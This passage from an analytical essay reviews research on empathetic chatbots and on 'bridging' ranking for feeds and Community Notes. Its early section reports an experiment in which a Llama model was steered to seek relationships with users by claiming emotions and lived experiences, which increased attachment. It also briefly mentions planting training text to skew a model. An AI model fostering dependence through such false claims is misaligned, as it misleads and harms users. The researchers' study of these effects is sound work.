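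Software classified 47% of the chatbot's text replies as empathetic, compared with 43% for the expressive voice and 29% for the neutral one. It also classified 15% of text replies as validating the user's feelings and 23% as mentioning the value of human connections. These categories overlap, so the percentages can't be added to get the total share of prosocial replies.

On average, participants became very slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less with other people. The study had no group without a chatbot, so holidays or the season could explain both changes. People who used the chatbot for longer each day ended up lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, meaning they felt they needed it and were distressed without it. But they chose how long to use it, so loneliness may have led them to use it more.

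With time spent held constant, the text group ended up more dependent than the voice groups, by about 0.1 points on a five-point scale. Fang and colleagues suggest that the emotional character of the text conversations may have contributed. Their exploratory analysis of the replies can't show this, because they randomised the format and the topic, not the amount of sympathy. People who wrote about painful problems would have received more sympathetic replies anyway. Typing is also more private than speaking, which could have contributed to the difference. Holding time constant can also distort the comparison, because the format affected how long people stayed.

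Other results suggest that more sympathy doesn't always lead to more dependence. The expressive voice gave empathetic replies far more often than the neutral voice, but its users were no more dependent. People who thought the chatbot recognised their feelings and showed concern tended to socialise more, while those who thought it shared their emotions tended to be more dependent. These are only correlations, but they support distinguishing acknowledgement from attachment.

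There is stronger evidence that a chatbot can cause attachment by acting like a friend. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) altered the internal calculations of a Llama model to make it seek or avoid a relationship with the user. The relationship-seeking versions simulated emotions, claimed lived experiences and showed a personal interest in the user. For four weeks, 2,028 UK adults each talked to a randomly assigned version every weekday.

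People whose chatbot sought a relationship felt sadder when conversations ended than people whose chatbot avoided one, by 6 points on a 100-point scale. They were also about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Their emotional and social health did not detectably improve.

The friendlier versions were 11 points more engaging in the first session but only 4 points more by the twentieth. Training on first impressions would therefore exaggerate how much people like this behaviour. But the experiment tested much more than compassion, so it isn't evidence that saying "I'm sorry, that sounds terrifying" makes people dependent.

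Sympathetic replies may also put users' privacy at risk. Cao, Laabadli and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes*, interviewed 21 people who had found a chatbot empathetic. Most did not believe the chatbot cared about them, but its apparent understanding still led them to share more sensitive information.

### Which bridging attributes carry the risk

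Compassion is probably the riskiest of the seven attributes, because it is closest to what Ibrahim and colleagues trained for. No study here trained models on each attribute separately, so any ranking is partly guesswork.

Affinity and respect are probably risky too. A chatbot that stresses what it has in common with a user may encourage attachment. Jigsaw's definition of respect includes acknowledging another person's validity, which can lead a chatbot to treat a false claim as reasonable. Personal stories are also risky, since claims of lived experience were part of the behaviour that increased attachment in Kirk and colleagues' experiment. Curiosity seems less likely to cause errors, but constant questions could draw out private information.

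Reasoning and nuance look safer than compassion because neither requires closeness or agreement, and PRISM's raters favoured them more. However, the classifiers don't check facts. "Coughing squeezes the chest and pushes blood around the body, so it can keep the heart going" might score well for reasoning because it makes a specific, polite argument. "Some people find that coughing helps, while others prefer to call an ambulance" might score well for nuance and be just as dangerous.

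## Whose views, and which truths, does bridging leave out?

Ranking by approval from both sides gives less visibility to whatever only one side supports, which can include minority opinions, unwelcome facts and angry protest. A rule that reserves places for large groups solves part of this problem, often with few drawbacks. The rest is harder because somebody, rather than a score, has to decide which facts are settled, which divides matter and when anger deserves attention.

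### Views that only one group holds

Revel and colleagues, who worked at Meta, illustrate the problem with six users, three red and three blue, on a site that can highlight three comments. Only two of the six approve of the comments with the highest diverse approval. The votes might look like this:

| Comment | Red approvers (of 3) | Blue approvers (of 3) | Maximin score |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | Ann | Dev | 0.33 |
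| Q | Ann | Dev | 0.33 |
| R | Ann | Dev | 0.33 |
| S | Bea, Cal | none | 0 |
| T | none | Eli, Fay | 0 |

Ranking by the maximin score, the lower of the two approval rates, fills the three places with P, Q and R. Ann and Dev like all three, and the other four users like none of them. Bea and Cal, who make up a third of the users, both like S, but it isn't selected.

Justified representation, a rule from the theory of committee elections, prevents this. If there are n users and k places, and at least n/k users all approve of the same comment, the selected list must include at least one comment that at least one of them approves of. Here n/k is 6/3, or 2, so the list has to include S for Bea and Cal and T for Eli and Fay. P, Q or R takes the third place, and everybody has a comment they like. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) points out that bridging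 methods typically lack such a guarantee.

The guarantee is weak because it requires only one satisfied member in a group, however large, and it doesn't cover groups smaller than n/k. But software can apply the rule without knowing anyone's politics or ethnicity, because the votes define the groups.

Revel and colleagues tested the rule on comments about campus protests and the right to assemble, drawn from two sessions on Remesh, the dialogue platform, with about 300 participants each. For each of ten questions, they selected eight comments, so a group needed about 38 people to have a claim. They ranked the comments in three ways, each with and without the rule. For diverse approval, they used the maximin score across people who described themselves as left, centre or right.

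| Ranked by | Users with no comment they approved of | The same, with the rule | Lists that already met the rule | Score without the rule ÷ score with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total approval | 18% | 5% | 30% | 1.05 |
| Diverse approval | 15% | 4% | 50% | 1.06 |
| Jigsaw's bridging attributes | 4% | 2% | 100% | 1.18 |

A ratio of 1.06 means that the lists chosen without the rule scored about 6% higher. The difference was small because one or two comments were always enough to represent every large group, which left at least six places to fill by score. The rule itself probably lowers scores even less, since the researchers used a quick method that fills the groups' places first. The lists ranked by bridging attributes already met the rule, so an exact method would have left them unchanged, with a ratio of 1.

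In the worst case, the rule greatly lowers the list's total score. In the six-user example, the three bridging comments have a combined maximin score of 1, but the list that represents everyone scores only 0.33, a ratio of 3. Revel and colleagues prove that for diverse approval this ratio can be as high as the number of places in the list. It can't be higher, because some list that meets the rule always includes the top-scoring comment, and k comments can't score more than k times as much as the best one.

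The limit falls when opinions cluster. Suppose users divide into a few groups, and everyone in each group approves of some shared comment. One comment per group then satisfies the rule, and the remaining places can go to the highest scorers:

highest possible ratio = places ÷ (places − groups)

With ten places and two groups, the ratio is at most 10/8, or 1.25, instead of 10. This limit holds for any score, including one based on wording. Without clusters, the ratio has no limit under a wording score, since a classifier could score every comment that a large group likes near zero.

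Ranking by wording met the rule every time, which is surprising because the classifiers don't use any information about who approves. Perhaps thoughtful comments appeal to many kinds of people, whereas diverse approval covers only three political groups. Revel and colleagues also suggest that the result could be an artifact of Remesh's software, which inferred most of the votes and may predict more approval for long comments. Long comments also tend to get higher scores from Jigsaw's classifiers. Until someone repeats the test with real votes, the result isn't a good reason to prefer wording scores. The researchers also only re-ranked old comments, so they couldn't observe how people would react to the new lists.

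Bridging can push down whole topics as well as individual views. In *Bridging in Social Media Feeds Censors Controversial Topics*, Milli, Thorburn and colleagues analysed 70 million links shared on Facebook. A simple form of bridging raised the quality of the websites among the top links but could also lower the rank of links about controversial subjects. An article on abortion competes for rank with one on gardening, and very few articles on abortion please both sides.

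A feed can satisfy justified representation and still leave out politics altogether. If everyone likes the same gardening article, that article represents every group. Milli and colleagues suggest taking the topic into account. A platform could, for example, decide how much space each topic gets and use diverse approval only to choose among articles on the same topic.

### Agreement and truth

Stray, who proposed maximum equal approval as a standard for chatbots, considers whether a chatbot asked about the shape of the earth should make the best case for a flat earth. Stray thinks hedging a fact as well supported as the earth's roundness would usually be tiresome. But if the user believes the earth is flat, Stray thinks leaving out that view would be disrespectful, and hopes the arguments for a round earth will be more convincing. If an important policy depended on the question, perhaps everyone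 should see the flat-earth arguments so that they can fail on their merits.

This makes the answer depend on who is asking, which is awkward for a standard of neutrality. Elsewhere in the essay, Stray discusses language models that gave different answers about which country Nagorno-Karabakh belongs to, depending on whether the question was in Armenian or Azerbaijani. Stray finds it straightforward that all users should get the same answer. A chatbot could follow both principles by giving everyone the same facts and explaining them at greater length to people who doubt them.

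Developers also need to decide which positions are too fringe to include. Stray would include a position if many people hold it or if it has serious consequences for many people. This keeps flat-earth arguments out of most answers, but a false belief held by a third of the country would still qualify. Stray also warns that someone could manipulate the test by making a view look more common than it is, for instance by planting text in a model's training data. A developer could exclude positions that contradict strong evidence, but someone would then have to judge the evidence, and much of the test's appeal is that developers can use a survey instead of making that judgment.

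People can approve of an answer for including their view without agreeing with all of it, which helps a little. An answer could therefore report that many people think a vaccine is dangerous, give their reasons and explain why the evidence is against them. But people who believe the vaccine is dangerous probably wouldn't approve. Stray cites research on the "hostile media effect", in which people on both sides of a heated dispute see even careful, balanced news stories as biased. The PARETO survey mostly avoided this difficulty by choosing disputes about values.

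Stray's best argument is that, if people care about accuracy, a side that notices missing evidence or a logical mistake in an answer will refuse to approve it. This should work when an error hurts one side. For example, if an answer about gun control exaggerates how often guns stop crimes, supporters of stricter laws have a reason to object. It works less well when an error suits both sides or when neither notices it. It can also backfire when the truth embarrasses one side, because that side may refuse to approve an accurate answer.

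*Can crowdsourcing rescue the social marketplace of ideas?* (2021) offers some support for the argument. It reports that polarized crowds can produce better content than like-minded teams, but adds that collaboration is essential and that reviewers with opposing opinions did not have to reach a consensus in the system it examined. People who rate a finished text can only reject it, so they can't correct each other's mistakes as people writing together can.

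Community Notes uses approval as a test of truth, and the notes that readers see are mostly accurate, but many false posts never get one. *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) found that US notes citing professional fact-checks reached readers 21.3% of the time, well above average. This suggests that good evidence helps to win people over, although fact-checkers may also choose claims that are easier to settle. Around the 2024 US presidential election, however, only 6.9% of notes about the election reached readers, compared with 14.7% of all notes. Election notes were also less likely to reach readers in Britain, France and Germany, though the gaps were smaller.

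Raters are also less useful as critics if they learn to predict the final outcome and rate to match it. In September 2022, the program began basing contributors' right to write notes on how often their ratings matched the final outcome. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared ratings before and after the change. The share of raters on the smaller side of the viewpoint scale fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and those who remained on that side moved closer to the middle. People who had been rating before the change shifted more than those who joined afterwards, so new raters don't fully explain the shift.

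The timing is suggestive, but Elon Musk also bought Twitter that October, which may have changed who took part and how they rated. Alimohammadi and colleagues propose giving more weight to raters whose judgements are consistent after the software accounts for their viewpoint, which could let people who regularly disagree with the majority keep their influence.

Stray's argument therefore better supports using approval as a second test than as the only one. A developer could check the facts first, then use approval to choose among accurate answers that differ in emphasis, order and tone. A true statement that annoys one side would stay in, though the developer would still need a trustworthy way to check it.

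### Which divide to bridge

Twitter built and tested Community Notes in the United States, where a single left-right scale describes most political conflict fairly well. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti checked whether the software's viewpoint scale also makes sense elsewhere, including in countries with many parties. They estimated each X account's politics from the members of parliament it followed, then compared these estimates with the notes on that account's posts.

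In all 13 countries studied, the scale tracked the main political divide. Accounts' positions on that divide predicted which side of the scale their notes fell on with an average AUC of 0.81, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC ranged from 0.73 in Israel to 0.85 in Poland. In Japan and Brazil, the scale partly reflected attitudes toward elites and institutions as well as left and right. So the software has the advantage of not simply imposing an American divide on everyone.

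A scale that finds the largest divide can miss a group whose members fall on both sides of it. Suppose a country has a left party, a right party and a small language minority whose members vote for both. Someone posts that schools should teach only in the majority language. Most people on the left and right approve, so the post scores well for diverse approval, even though nearly everyone in the minority objects.

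One remedy is to treat the minority as its own group, as Konya and colleagues did with Palestinian citizens of Israel. Under the maximin score, the minority could then keep the post from ranking highly. But each added group gives more people a veto. Stray thinks it may be practical to consider only three to five groups, so whoever chooses the groups decides which minorities get a veto.

Justified representation doesn't require a list of groups. Revel and colleagues argue that this suits people with overlapping identities, because combining categories such as religion, age, education and place soon produces groups with nothing meaningful in common. Their rule treats people as a group only if they approve of the same comment. It would give a large enough language minority a place for its own view, but it wouldn't stop the hostile post from ranking first.

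The relevant divide also changes with the subject. Andreou and Sirivianos found that trust in institutions forms a second divide on Community Notes. They report that notes about immigration split raters almost entirely along the left-right line, while notes about Ukraine and Russia split them about equally along both divides. They leave open whether X should require agreement across both divides, which would be stricter than the present rule, or across either one, which would be more permissive. Requiring both would make published notes more widely acceptable, but it would also let people who distrust health agencies block more notes about vaccines.

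For small language communities, the bigger obstacle is a lack of raters. Notes in Greek script had a median of 19 ratings, compared with 37 for all notes. Only 7.8% of Greek notes were published, compared with 10.9% overall. When Andreou and Sirivianos adjusted for the number of ratings, the Greek rate rose to 11.7%. Of the ten language communities they examined, only Hindi stayed below the overall rate after this adjustment. Recruiting more raters would probably help these communities more than changing the formula.

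Defenders of bridging can fairly reply that every ranking favours some groups, and that an engagement-based feed does so without anyone having to name them. If a platform publishes the groups it uses, people who feel left out can at least challenge the list. That is a reason to publish the groups, but it doesn't show that any particular choice of groups is right.

### Anger and protest

In *Algorithmic Systems Designed to Reduce Polarization Could Hurt Democracy, Not Help It*, Clyde (2022) responds to an early paper in which Ovadya proposed bridging. Clyde argues that "sometimes extremes are good and necessary to move society forward", and worries that a feed optimized for understanding would soften debate and silence some views. Climate campaigners, for instance, might have to tone down alarming news to keep their audience.

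The objection applies differently to scoring posts for respect and to ranking them by diverse approval. A respect score would push down a tenant's furious post about mould in council housing, even if people on the left and right both sympathized. Ranking by diverse approval would push down a movement's demands if most of the other side rejected them, however politely the movement made them.

Demands for civility can fall hardest on the people with the most reason to be angry. Revel and colleagues cite research showing that civility classifiers disproportionately flag comments about experiencing racism and comments in African-American English. A feed that demotes such comments may look more respectful because readers see fewer accounts of racism.

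The political theorist Chantal Mouffe values open conflict in her "agonistic" view of democracy. She assumes that factions have incompatible values and goals, so debate won't end in agreement. In her view, democracy works if opponents treat each other as adversaries to compete with instead of enemies to destroy. On this view, a fierce campaign can be healthy, and a calm feed may only be hiding a conflict, which benefits whoever already has power.

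Advocates of bridging cite Mouffe too. Stray argues that excluding radical or even repugnant factions from democratic debate risks reducing politics to a raw struggle for power, so a chatbot should represent their views fairly. This is a good answer for chatbots, because a reply can give each side a paragraph that puts its case forcefully, and neither side has to become more moderate to be included.

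It's less convincing for feeds, which have to rank posts that people have already written. Mouffe's adversaries could accept the aim of mutual understanding and trust, but a strong case for one side will rarely score well on diverse approval. A platform could get closer to the aim by asking opponents whether a post helped them understand the other side or treated them as legitimate opponents. An angry post might pass that test without changing anyone's mind. Collecting such answers would be much harder than counting likes.

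Treating both sides equally is also a problem when one has much more power. If a few landlords and thousands of tenants count as two sides, requiring equal approval from both gives each landlord far more influence than each tenant. Stray accepts that neutrality can be unjust in such cases. The defence is that a popular chatbot has to answer thousands of controversial questions that nobody foresaw, and that equal respect for the people on each side is the best default when developers know nothing more specific. This default is reasonable, but someone still has to decide when to depart from it.

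### Who should choose the objective

Platforms make these decisions now. They have the data and the engineers, and they can quickly reverse a change that goes wrong. They also profit from attention and have political allies to protect. According to an internal Facebook document that Ovadya quotes, the company's policy team "commonly veto" launches that would hurt "politically sensitive actors".

Letting users choose how their feeds are ranked would respect their differences and take power away from the companies. In one version, called middleware, outside firms would supply the rankings. Francis Fukuyama and colleagues, who advocate middleware, admit that it might help groups retreat further into their own views, but they consider concentrated platform power the greater danger. Ovadya doubts that user choice would stop politicians from profiting from outrage, and compares feeds to cars, which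 companies may design as they like as long as the cars are unlikely to harm people in normal use. Users could similarly choose among rankings that all meet a minimum standard for bridging.

An elected government could impose such a standard on every platform at once, so that no company would lose users to a more sensational rival. It would also have a stronger democratic mandate than a company. But politicians in office might favour rankings that help them stay there. Ovadya points out that people who don't trust incumbents to write campaign finance rules have the same reason not to trust them with the rules on attention.

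Ovadya would rather put the question to the people affected, with bridging as the default. One way to do this is a citizens' panel, in which a varied group of ordinary people spends several days hearing from experts and discussing the options. Clyde praises these panels for producing opinions that members can endorse on reflection, and cites evidence that they reduce polarization, but doesn't propose that they set ranking goals. Whoever chooses the experts and the questions can also steer a panel's result, a company may ignore it, and it's unclear whom to invite when a platform operates in nearly every country.

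A panel of citizens still seems the best choice for setting the goal, as long as it doesn't have to design the software. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti note that the thresholds and penalties in Community Notes determine how much divisive content goes without a note. Few citizens could choose those penalties, but a panel could decide how many accurate notes it would give up to avoid publishing a false one. Engineers could then look for the settings that come closest to that ratio, and independent fact-checkers could test a sample of published and rejected notes to see how close the settings came.
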